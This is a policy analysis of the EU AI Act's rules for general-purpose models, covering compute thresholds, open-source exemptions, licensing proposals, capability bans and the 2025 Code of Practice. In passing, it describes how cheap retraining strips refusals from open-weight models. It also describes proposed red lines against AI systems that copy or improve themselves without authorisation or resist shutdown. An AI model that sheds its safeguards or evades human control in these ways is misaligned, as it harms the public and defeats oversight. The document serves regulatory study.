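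The German, French and Italian governments together came close to having a veto. In 2023 the EU had about 448 million people, of whom 84 million lived in Germany, 68 million in France and 59 million in Italy. Together the three countries had 211 million people, or 47%. The other 24 member states had 53%, well short of the 65% that a qualified majority needs. The 24 could have outvoted the three only because a blocking minority must include at least four states.

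| Governments withholding their votes | Share of EU population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 34% | The law passes |
| Germany, France and Italy | 47% | The law passes, because only three states object |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 47% | Blocked |
| France, Italy, Poland and Malta | 37% | Blocked, even with Germany in favour |

The three countries needed only one small ally to block the law, so the Spanish presidency, which was negotiating for the Council, could not safely offer Parliament anything they firmly rejected.

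### The compromise of November and the December deal

Spain responded with a draft, dated 28 November, that merged the two institutions' positions. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) sets out the text in full. The draft put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on models with "systemic risk", and let providers show compliance with both through codes of practice. The presidency assured governments that the provisions contained "only very limited obligations". The draft kept codes, which Paris, Berlin and Rome wanted, but backed them with legal duties.

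Negotiators began the last round on 6 December and reached a deal on 9 December. The resulting law differs from the November draft in several ways.

| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption based on computation | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Enough to bring a model into the class | One criterion for designation |
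| Model evaluation | Required for every general-purpose model | Required only for models with systemic risk |
| Changing the thresholds | Implementing act | Delegated act |
| Open-source models without systemic risk | Presidency asked governments whether to exempt them | Exempt from some duties |

The class of models with extra duties grew, while the duties on other models shrank. The 10^26 figure matched the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, and no known model had yet reached it. At 10^25, the class probably included GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini from the start. The switch from implementing acts to delegated acts was a concession to Parliament, which can veto only delegated acts.

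The reasons the three governments gave way are partly guesswork. No European developer was known to have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, so the heavier duties would not apply to Mistral and Aleph Alpha at first. Continued opposition would also have blocked the whole AI Act a few months before a European election. France kept objecting into the new year, but the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 2 February 2024.

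### How a model enters the class

Article 51, which the European Commission reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026, calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to assess whether a model has high-impact capabilities. In practice the presumption at 10^25 FLOP does most of the work, and the amount of computation follows from four quantities:

*computation = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time*

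An Nvidia H100, one of the specialised chips (accelerators) that train AI models, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this example assumes that they average 35% of their peak. At that rate, a 90-day run (7.776 million seconds) on 10,000 accelerators uses 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000, or about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Act presumes systemic risk. With 3,000 accelerators, a run of the same length uses about 8 × 10^24 FLOP and stays below the Act's threshold. Reaching the threshold in 90 days takes about 3,700 accelerators. It would have taken about 370 under Bas's threshold of 10^24, and about 37,000 under the November draft.

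The duty to notify the Commission within two weeks also covers models still in development, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. In the example, the 10,000-chip run crosses 10^25 operations after about 33 days. The developer can calculate this before training starts, so it should notify the Commission within the first two weeks, about eleven weeks before training ends.

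A provider that disputes the classification has the burden of showing that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. Article 52 does not suspend the duties while the Commission decides. A model trained on a vast number of satellite images that also handles a little text might have a good case, unlike a general chatbot above the threshold.

Designation works in the other direction, for models that the presumption misses. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

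- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
- the size or quality of the training data;
- the computation used, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy;
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as a named example;
- results on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools;
- reach in the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users;
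- the number of registered end users.

The mention of biological sequences matters for catastrophic risk because it lets the Commission designate a fairly small general-purpose model that is unusually good at biology. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

Under the amended Article 97, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Commission can update the threshold by delegated act for five years from 1 August 2024. This power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can veto a particular act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. A new threshold could therefore take effect within half a year of its adoption, much faster than an amendment.

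### The 2025 guidelines

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and ability to perform many distinct tasks, which leaves a lot of room for argument. The Commission narrowed this definition in guidelines adopted on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather does not qualify, however much computation went into it.

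To choose the figure, the Commission compared eight existing models. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One of them has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which for this model gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

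The 10^23 figure is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. The research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models at that scale and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Parliament's Article 28b would have put most of them, and many smaller ones, under a full duty to manage risk.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company cannot know or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. This rule spares thousands of small companies that adapt models to their own needs. But it also leaves out modifications that take little computation and can still be harmful, such as those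 that remove safeguards.

### Computation compared with other tests

Computation is a useful first filter because a developer knows it before anyone can test the finished model. Measuring it costs almost nothing compared with training, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts at tens of millions of euros for a model at the threshold. Outsiders can also check the figure. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes to the Austrian regulator RTR. Where a company publishes less, a regulator can compare its declared figure with chip purchases, electricity use and rental bills.

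Computation also correlates well with overall performance, which is why Bas recommended it. However, he noted that it predicts performance on individual tasks less reliably and that a few abilities decline as models grow. He added that drug-discovery models and AI-assisted malware can be dangerous with little computation. He concluded that regulators should combine computation with other benchmarks.

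Capability tests measure what the law is meant to control. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous regardless of its training budget. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so these tests come too late to trigger precautions during training. Weak prompting can also make a capable model look harmless, and a developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold has little reason to prompt well. In any case, someone must first decide which of several hundred models are worth an expensive evaluation. The Act uses a computation threshold for this, and Article 55 requires providers of models above it to test them. The Commission may add benchmarks to Article 51, but the July 2026 text contains none.

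The EU's Digital Services Act already puts special duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with the audience, such as disinformation, but is close to useless for a biological attack, which takes only one user. The number also becomes known only after release, and the publisher of a downloadable model may have no registered users. Demoting the 10,000-user test to a criterion for designation was therefore a sensible change for addressing catastrophic risk.

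A test based on developer spending would cover the company instead of the model. A laboratory that kept spending billions on research would stay covered even if it spread its computation over ten models or trained them more efficiently. But the test would miss a small company with a cheap and dangerous model. It would also fit awkwardly into a law that regulates products, and accountants would have to decide what counts as AI spending in a conglomerate. California's SB 53 (2025) covers models above 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU could similarly add company size to Annex XIII as a supplement to computation.

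### How the threshold ages

Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement halves every year. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in December 2026, which would need about 460 of the accelerators in the example instead of 3,700. The model would be as dangerous as before but well below the threshold.

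Computation after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, causes a different problem. Developers increasingly improve their models afterwards by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the computation used for this counts towards the total, as does that used for any other activity before deployment that is meant to enhance capabilities. The run on 3,000 accelerators, for example, ended at about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another 23 days of reinforcement learning on the same chips would push the total just over 10^25. The model would enter the class only at the end of training, and a developer that had not planned the extra stage would have given no early notice.

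Computation at the time of use does not count toward the training total, even though many recent models can solve harder problems by working through more intermediate steps before answering. Smaller models can also learn from the outputs of larger ones. Recital 111 counts the computation used to generate such synthetic data, but it does not mention the far greater computation used to train the larger model.

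*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The AI Omnibus was the obvious opportunity to change the threshold through legislation, but it did not amend Article 51, and in July the threshold was still 10^25.

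The two trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. It should rise if the class is meant to single out the most advanced models, because 10^25 no longer does that, and fall if the class is meant to catch models that can do catastrophic harm, because such models take less and less compute to train. In 2023, Bas similarly expected algorithmic progress to push the threshold down, and better understanding of existing models and of how to manage their risks to push it up. The wording of Article 51 favours singling out the most advanced models, since updates to the threshold must "reflect the state of the art".

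Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would free the AI Office from supervising models that several companies had already surpassed. But a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is probably more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, and it would no longer be covered unless the Commission designated it individually. If the threshold stays at 10^25, a small supervisor responsible for forty models may supervise all of them badly. Adding a second threshold, which the Commission mentioned as a possibility in 2024, looks better than raising the current one. The AI Office could still get early notice of every model above 10^25 and concentrate its own testing on those above 10^26. However, a delegated act could not create two sets of duties, because Article 55 contains only one. Until legislators amend it, the AI Office could only treat the two groups differently by supervising one more strictly than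 the other.

### Open-source models

Parliament's text and the Council's 2022 position both covered general-purpose models whether or not their developers released them under open-source licences. The final Act exempts open-source models from some duties. Under Article 53, a provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence need not write technical documentation for the AI Office or prepare information for companies that build on the model. An open-source provider outside the EU also need not appoint a representative inside it. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content.

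In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. A licence that allows only research use, or that requires large companies to obtain separate permission, does not qualify. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required such permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so on this reading Llama 3.1 falls outside the exemption regardless of how much computation was used to train it.

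The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which is logical. It removes duties to provide information, and anyone can inspect a published model. But publication does not reveal whether a model can help to build a weapon, and it makes the danger harder to reduce. Bas argued for this limit in October 2023, saying that evaluation matters more for open models because the developer loses control over them and must be confident beforehand that they cannot cause unacceptable harm. Recital 112 similarly describes early notification as especially valuable for models that a provider plans to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

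The underlying problem is that nobody can take back published weights. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, copies spread across mirrors and file-sharing networks, and removing a model's safeguards takes little money or expertise. Thousands of versions without safeguards are freely available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Licence terms help little, and Meta's open models were allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open model the order would affect only the copy on the provider's own page.

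There are also good arguments for open release. Outside researchers can study a model's inner workings, which companies rarely allow with closed models. Start-ups and public bodies can run a model on their own computers without relying on an American supplier. Open release also spreads power over the technology among more people, which some consider a safety benefit. It is also unclear how much a European rule would achieve. CFG cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average, and most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. A European developer that withholds a model's weights may delay misuse only until a Chinese laboratory publishes an equivalent.

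That last argument is strong against a ban on open release but weaker against evaluation, because evaluation does not stop the release of harmless models. It is also weaker for a model ahead of all others, since no published equivalent exists and three months of warning may greatly help the people who must prepare defences. CFG proposes release standards under which openness grows with demonstrated safety, rather than a ban or unrestricted release. When a model is valuable but too risky to release to everyone, only verified researchers could download it. The Act contains no such scale. It requires the provider to mitigate systemic risk and lets the provider judge whether publication is compatible with that. A provider would struggle to defend publishing the weights if its tests had found serious help with pathogens and it knew that users could strip out the refusals in an afternoon.

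Under the rule on modifiers, the provider's decision is nearly the only point at which the chapter on general-purpose models can intervene. To become a provider, someone modifying Llama 3.1 405B would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the model's original computation. Retraining it for a day on eight accelerators to remove its refusals takes about 2.4 × 10^20, some fifty thousand times less. Lowering the one-third rule enough to cover that would also cover nearly every company that adapts a model for customer service. A narrower amendment could ignore computation and make anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a systemic-risk model, and offers the result to others, responsible as its provider. It would reach companies and the larger websites, but not an anonymous uploader outside Europe.

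## 2023–2025: Licences, approval before release and banned capabilities

Under the deal of December 2023, a provider must notify the Commission of its most capable models but does not need anyone's approval to release them. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers, campaigners and some company executives called for stronger provisions, which the AI Act does not contain. They proposed requiring developers to obtain a licence before release or even before training, banning models with certain capabilities, and requiring cloud companies to identify customers who train very large models.

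### How a licence would work

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the case for licences five months before the deal. The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They considered voluntary certification, a supervisor that could impose fines, and a licence. A licence requires a developer to show compliance first, while a fine punishes it after it has broken the rules.

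The authors thought a government could require a licence to release a model, and possibly another to develop it. Combined with the safety standards they proposed, the procedure would look roughly like this:

1. Before a large training run, the developer shows that it can protect the model from theft, has assessed the risks of the run and keeps a register of safety incidents.
2. It tests partly trained copies and then the finished model, both for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably people can control it.
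3. Outside experts test the model too, with enough access and time to do the job properly.
4. The authority grants a licence, grants one with conditions, or refuses.
5. After release, the developer repeats a lighter assessment, for example every three months and before each large update. It must be able to withdraw the model quickly.

The development licence in step 1 exists because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use new models internally while still testing them. Step 5 would be hard to reconcile with published weights.

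Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the most dangerous activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. In 2023 they did not think that released models had such dangerous capabilities, and they warned that licensing those models could be excessive. A regulator would have to make that judgement again for current models.

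Licensing had prominent support in the United States. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for approving the most capable models, cites Senate testimony in favour of licensing from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licences in their framework for a US AI law.

None of the texts from the Commission, Parliament or Council included a licence for general-purpose models. The October 2023 paper by Bas came close in one respect. It would have obliged providers to show, with independent experts involved, that risks had fallen to an "overall residual risk reasonably judged to be acceptable". A company that could not show this would have broken the law by releasing the model, but no official would have had to approve the result. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic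 risks but does not specify how much risk may remain. As of October 2026, the Act still relies on notification.

### Medicines and aircraft

The EU already requires approval before sale in other industries. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug there must apply to the European Medicines Agency. A scientific committee has 210 days, excluding the time the company takes to answer questions, to assess whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated disease and group of patients. The Commission then has 67 days to decide whether to approve it. The company also needs permission during development to run its clinical trials.

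The EU Aviation Safety Agency certifies each aircraft design, and a company that designs large aeroplanes must itself hold an approval. Even a test flight needs a permit. The agency's specifications for large aeroplanes require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and that any combination of failures that could cause one is expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

The procedure would transfer to AI more easily than the standard of proof. Regulators judge a drug by comparing patients who take it with patients who do not, and engineers estimate an aircraft's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. Nobody can yet calculate a language model's behaviour from its components. Regulators also approve a drug for a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has no single use for them to assess.

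Licensing AI may also be politically difficult, because its supporters are asking ministers to act before any disaster comparable to thalidomide. The first European directive on medicines, which made authorisation before sale compulsory in 1965, came after that sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

### A pass mark for a model

Anderljung and colleagues proposed four categories of risk, each with its own rule on release.

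| Finding | Their example | Rule on release |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who receives the weights |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them | Strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
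| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, and possibly deletion |

The first and last rows are easy to apply. Most disputes would concern the two in the middle, where the same knowledge can be used for vaccine research or for an attack. Under the paper's proposal, a capability would count as dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without the model. That is sensible for a single decision, since blocking a model achieves little if a library offers the same help. But over several years, each new model might be only slightly more helpful than those already on the market, so a series of small increases in risk could all pass.

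An aviation-style numerical limit would require a great deal of testing. If the law allowed a model's safeguards to fail on no more than one in 10,000 dangerous requests, evaluators would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to show compliance with 95% confidence. This follows from a standard statistical rule that *n* attempts without a failure support, at that confidence level, a failure rate below 3/*n*. A model exactly at the limit would still help about ten times if 1,000 people each made 100 dangerous requests. These numbers are invented, and they are optimistic because real attackers change their methods after each refusal.

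For now, a workable pass mark would probably specify the evidence required rather than a probability. It could list the tests a developer must run, how many weeks independent experts must spend attacking the safeguards, and which results lead to stricter conditions. This would be less demanding than the aviation rule, but an official could check whether a company had met it.

### What specialists supported in 2023

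In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed specialists on what laboratories should do. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

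On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. The statements closest to the provisions discussed here received these mean scores:

| Laboratories should | Mean score |
|---|---|
| assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| commission outside audits of models before deployment | 1.8 |
| pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.6 |
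| check customers' identities before giving access to powerful models | 1.4 |
| register large training runs with a state body | 1.1 |
| notify a state body before deployment | 0.9 |

None of the 50 statements mentioned a licence. The two that involved the state in training or deployment scored well below the one on outside audits, which 98% of respondents supported. Schuett and colleagues guessed that respondents were unsure which state body the statement on training runs meant, since the survey did not name one. The survey is therefore good evidence that respondents supported outside testing, but it provides little evidence of their views on licensing.

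Even the evidence on testing has limits. The researchers chose whom to invite and acknowledged a likely bias towards experts they knew. They kept the statements abstract, which probably raised agreement, and did not ask for reasons or specify when a practice should begin. Respondents who believed that laboratories should commission audits may also oppose a law requiring them to. The groups were small, with 25 respondents from laboratories and 13 each from academia and civil society, so one academic moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement would have raised the academic average by 0.3.

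### Assessors, tests, delay and incumbents

A licensing authority needs people who understand the most advanced models at least as well as the applicants do. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator without such staff may come to depend on the industry it supervises. For example, the US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The EU has also been slow to prepare much simpler checks. According to Recital 2 of the AI Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, late standards and national conformity assessment frameworks that were not ready in time contributed to a heavier burden on companies.

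Supporters can reply that a licence would cover few models. Assuming that ten assessors spend three months on each model, or 2.5 person-years, ten models a year would need 25 full-time assessors and forty would need 100. These numbers are small for an EU agency, although laboratories compete for the same people and pay much more. The compute threshold therefore matters even more for a licence than for the present duties.

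The lack of agreed tests is a harder problem. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that evaluation was at an early stage, and they wanted tests that were standardised, objective and strongly indicative of dangerous capabilities. If, for example, one of twenty models a year is dangerous, and a test detects 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, it will flag an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year. About 70% of the flagged models will be safe, and one in five dangerous models will pass the test and be approved.

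The harm from false alarms depends on what the authority does with a flagged model. If it refuses a licence outright, it blocks two harmless models for every dangerous one. If it requires further testing or a limited release, a false alarm delays a harmless model's full release by weeks instead of preventing it. This favours licences with conditions over a simple yes or no, though it does nothing about dangerous models that pass the test.

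If approving a model took as long as the two medicine deadlines combined, 277 days or about nine months, a developer in the EU could wait three times as long as its lead lasts. By the estimate cited earlier, the best open models trail the best closed ones by about three months. The law could set a short deadline after which the licence counts as granted, but an overloaded authority would then approve models by missing the deadline. Letting a few hundred vetted users try the model while the assessment continues would make the delay less harmful to developers and give assessors more information.

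Critics also suspect large companies of supporting licences because they can afford the paperwork and newcomers cannot. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for such companies, conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggested subsidies for smaller applicants. A high threshold would help more, because a start-up that adapts someone else's model would not need a licence. It would not help a company such as Mistral, which would first need a licence just as it was trying to catch up.

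The survey offers weak evidence against the simplest version of this suspicion. Respondents from AI laboratories rated notifying the state before deployment at 0.5 on average, compared with 1.5 among academics. If laboratory staff saw state control mainly as protection from rivals, one would expect them to have given the higher rating. But the difference was not statistically significant, staff may think differently from executives, and notification is much milder than a licence.

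Of these obstacles, the lack of agreed tests most weakens the case for licences. Funding can provide assessors, and deadlines and thresholds can limit the other drawbacks. But an authority that cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones will approve or refuse them more or less arbitrarily. Compulsory outside testing is less affected, because an imperfect test still produces useful information when no release depends on a single result.

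### Why Article 5 does not ban dangerous capabilities

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned four kinds of practice: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, certain kinds of social scoring, and some police use of live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places. The negotiators added four more: predicting from profiling alone whether someone will commit a crime, building face databases by untargeted scraping, inferring emotions at work or in education, and sorting people by biometric data to deduce traits such as race or political opinions. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that groups such as AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and Access Now played an important part in defending fundamental rights during the process.

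That history partly explains why the bans in Article 5 do not cover weapons or loss of control. The organisations that pressed for bans worked on surveillance and discrimination, and they could point to existing products. Groups concerned with catastrophe mostly asked for testing and risk management instead. The article's legal form is another reason. The amended text from Osborne Clarke shows that it prohibits placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it for specified practices, whereas a general-purpose model may be able to help with a biological weapon whether or not anyone wants it to. Legislators may also have thought a ban unnecessary, because making biological weapons is already a crime and the chapter on general-purpose models covers systemic risk.

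A ban would still go further than Article 55, which requires a provider to mitigate the risk, because a provider can argue that it has done enough. Breaches of Article 5 also carry higher maximum fines, 7% of worldwide annual turnover compared with 3% for breaches by providers of general-purpose models.

The 2026 ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent is the best available model for drafting a ban on capabilities, because whether it covers a system not built for that purpose depends on the provider's safeguards. Recital 12 of the AI Omnibus gives examples, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

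A ban in the same form on "serious help in making a biological weapon" would face three problems. First, an inspector can try an app to see whether it undresses people, but confirming that instructions for a pathogen would work takes specialists and may itself be dangerous. Second, the standard of "sufficiently reduce" suits a harm that happens thousands of times, whereas a single success with a pathogen could be a catastrophe. Third, under the recital, providers are expected to guard against circumvention "without significant technical modification". Retraining an open model for a day to remove its refusals might count as significant modification and so fall outside this expectation, although it is the easiest way around the safeguards.

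The Council or Parliament could add a ban on a catastrophic capability the next time the Commission proposes to amend the Act, as they did with the 2026 ban. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council introduced that ban in its negotiating mandate in March 2026, and Parliament added an equivalent. The Act also requires the Commission to keep the list of bans under review. No ban on a catastrophic capability had entered Article 5 by October 2026.

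### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners have sought such bans at the international level. According to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (22 September 2025), more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable bans on certain AI behaviours and uses. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley led the campaign.

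The call does not commit its signatories to particular bans. In the post *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisers offer examples of two kinds. Some concern human decisions, such as handing the launch of nuclear weapons to an AI system. Others concern the systems themselves, and would ban:

- the deployment of systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction;
- the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure;
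- systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation;
- systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them.

The organisers envisaged a treaty that national authorities would carry out, partly by licensing advanced systems, with an international body to verify compliance. They cited as precedents the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both negotiated during the Cold War. Their best argument is that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would cross borders. A treaty would also answer the complaint that strict European rules only help competitors elsewhere.

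Readers of the post objected that the Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent for enforcement, because it has no effective inspection system and the Soviet Union violated it. They also said that the ban on self-improvement is hard to define, since developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and that requiring human authorisation might change little if a tired employee approves everything. One of the organisers accepted the point about verification and suggested inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The organisers said they left out the word "extinction" because it would have stopped most heads of state and organisations from signing. The omission made a broad coalition possible, but the coalition's breadth is weak evidence that the signatories would agree on specific prohibitions.

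The organisers planned for governments to endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define them further at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. A UN resolution or a joint statement by willing states would then open treaty negotiations by the end of the year. The campaign quickly received about 300 media mentions, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the call to the UN Security Council. At the end of July 2026, however, the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines still carried an appeal for governments to reach an agreement by December. No treaty that bans such capabilities is in force.

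### Checks on cloud customers

A licence or a ban works only if the authorities know who is training large models. Cloud companies could tell them under a "know your customer" rule like those for banks. A company would verify the identity of anyone who rents enough of its chips for a very large training run and report the run to a regulator. This differs from checking the identities of people who use a finished model, which Schuett and colleagues asked about and Bas recommended.

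Such customers are easy to notice because, under the assumptions in the earlier example, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,700 accelerators, or 8 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, that costs €16 million. Under Article 52, only the developer must notify the Commission. The rule would give regulators a second source of information, and they would receive it before the model existed.

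The rule would still leave large gaps. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside cloud company would report them. A customer could switch cloud companies between stages of training, and each would see only part of the computation. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it cannot normally see what the customer is training without inspecting confidential data. The rule would therefore be most useful against unknown developers and would add little to what regulators know about the leading ones.

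The United States came closer to adopting the rule than the EU did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to propose that US cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The department's draft of January 2024 also required the companies to verify foreign customers' identities, but the department had not adopted it when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. An order from January 2021 still called for identity checks on foreign customers but did not cover training runs. In May 2025 the department warned cloud companies that they might need an export licence if they knew a customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or for the military intelligence services of certain countries.

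The AI Act places no such duty on cloud companies. Adding one would take an amendment or a separate law. The legal basis looks firmer than for a licence to develop models, because companies sell cloud computing across borders. In April 2025 the Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant mainly to expand Europe's data-centre capacity, and legislators could add the duty to such a bill. The duty would have limited direct effect, since developers have trained most of the largest models outside the EU.

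## 2024–2025: Turning the safety duties into a Code of Practice

The four duties in Article 55 of the AI Act cover evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security. The article does not specify which risks a provider must look for, how much risk may remain after mitigation, or how many days it has to report a death. Between autumn 2024 and July 2025, independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote answers to most of these questions into the Code of Practice.

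### Why the details went into a code

The November 2023 compromise had combined legal duties with the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted, so a code was part of the political bargain. Methods for testing models were also changing too quickly to set out in a statute. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". They chaired and vice-chaired the working groups that drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which deals with Article 55.

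The Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for a code. The final text came out on 10 July, and the duties began to apply on 2 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce the duties for another year, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What signing does

A company that signs the Code agrees to show compliance by following it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* (2025), a forum post for safety researchers, predicted that signatories would also face fewer intrusive audits and that the Commission might take signing into account when setting fines.

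Some commentators overstated the Code's legal effect. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that signatories would enjoy a "presumption of conformity". However, under the Code's statement of objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the recital of the AI Omnibus quoted earlier rules out a presumption. A company could therefore carry out every measure in the Code and still lose a case under Article 55. CSET also expected the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act, which would have given it general validity. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, only confirmed that the Code was adequate, and the Omnibus later removed the power to adopt such an act.

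Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has to meet Article 55 by some other method and explain that method to the AI Office. The European Commission announced that it would apply stricter controls to these companies. The Code also affects them indirectly, because officials used to reports in the Code's format will probably judge other reports against it.

### Which risks every signatory must assess

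The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, alongside cyber attacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation. The third draft moved discrimination and most other threats to fundamental rights into an appendix of risks that companies could consider. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the drafters' work as mainly streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text.

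People who had negotiated the AI Act considered the change substantive. In March 2025 Parliament's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen together with Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council, and six current and former members of Parliament from several parties. They objected that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they said the negotiators had never intended. Article 3 names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, and under EU case law only the legislature can decide the essential points of a law. They also accused the drafters of confusing which models the extra duties cover with which risks their providers must assess. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, left the drafting process in protest at the treatment of risks to reliable information.

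The drafters could also point to Article 3, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Discrimination arguably fails that test, because recruitment software discriminated against people long before such models existed. But the letter's argument was stronger for the Act as a whole, because Recital 110 includes discrimination among its examples.

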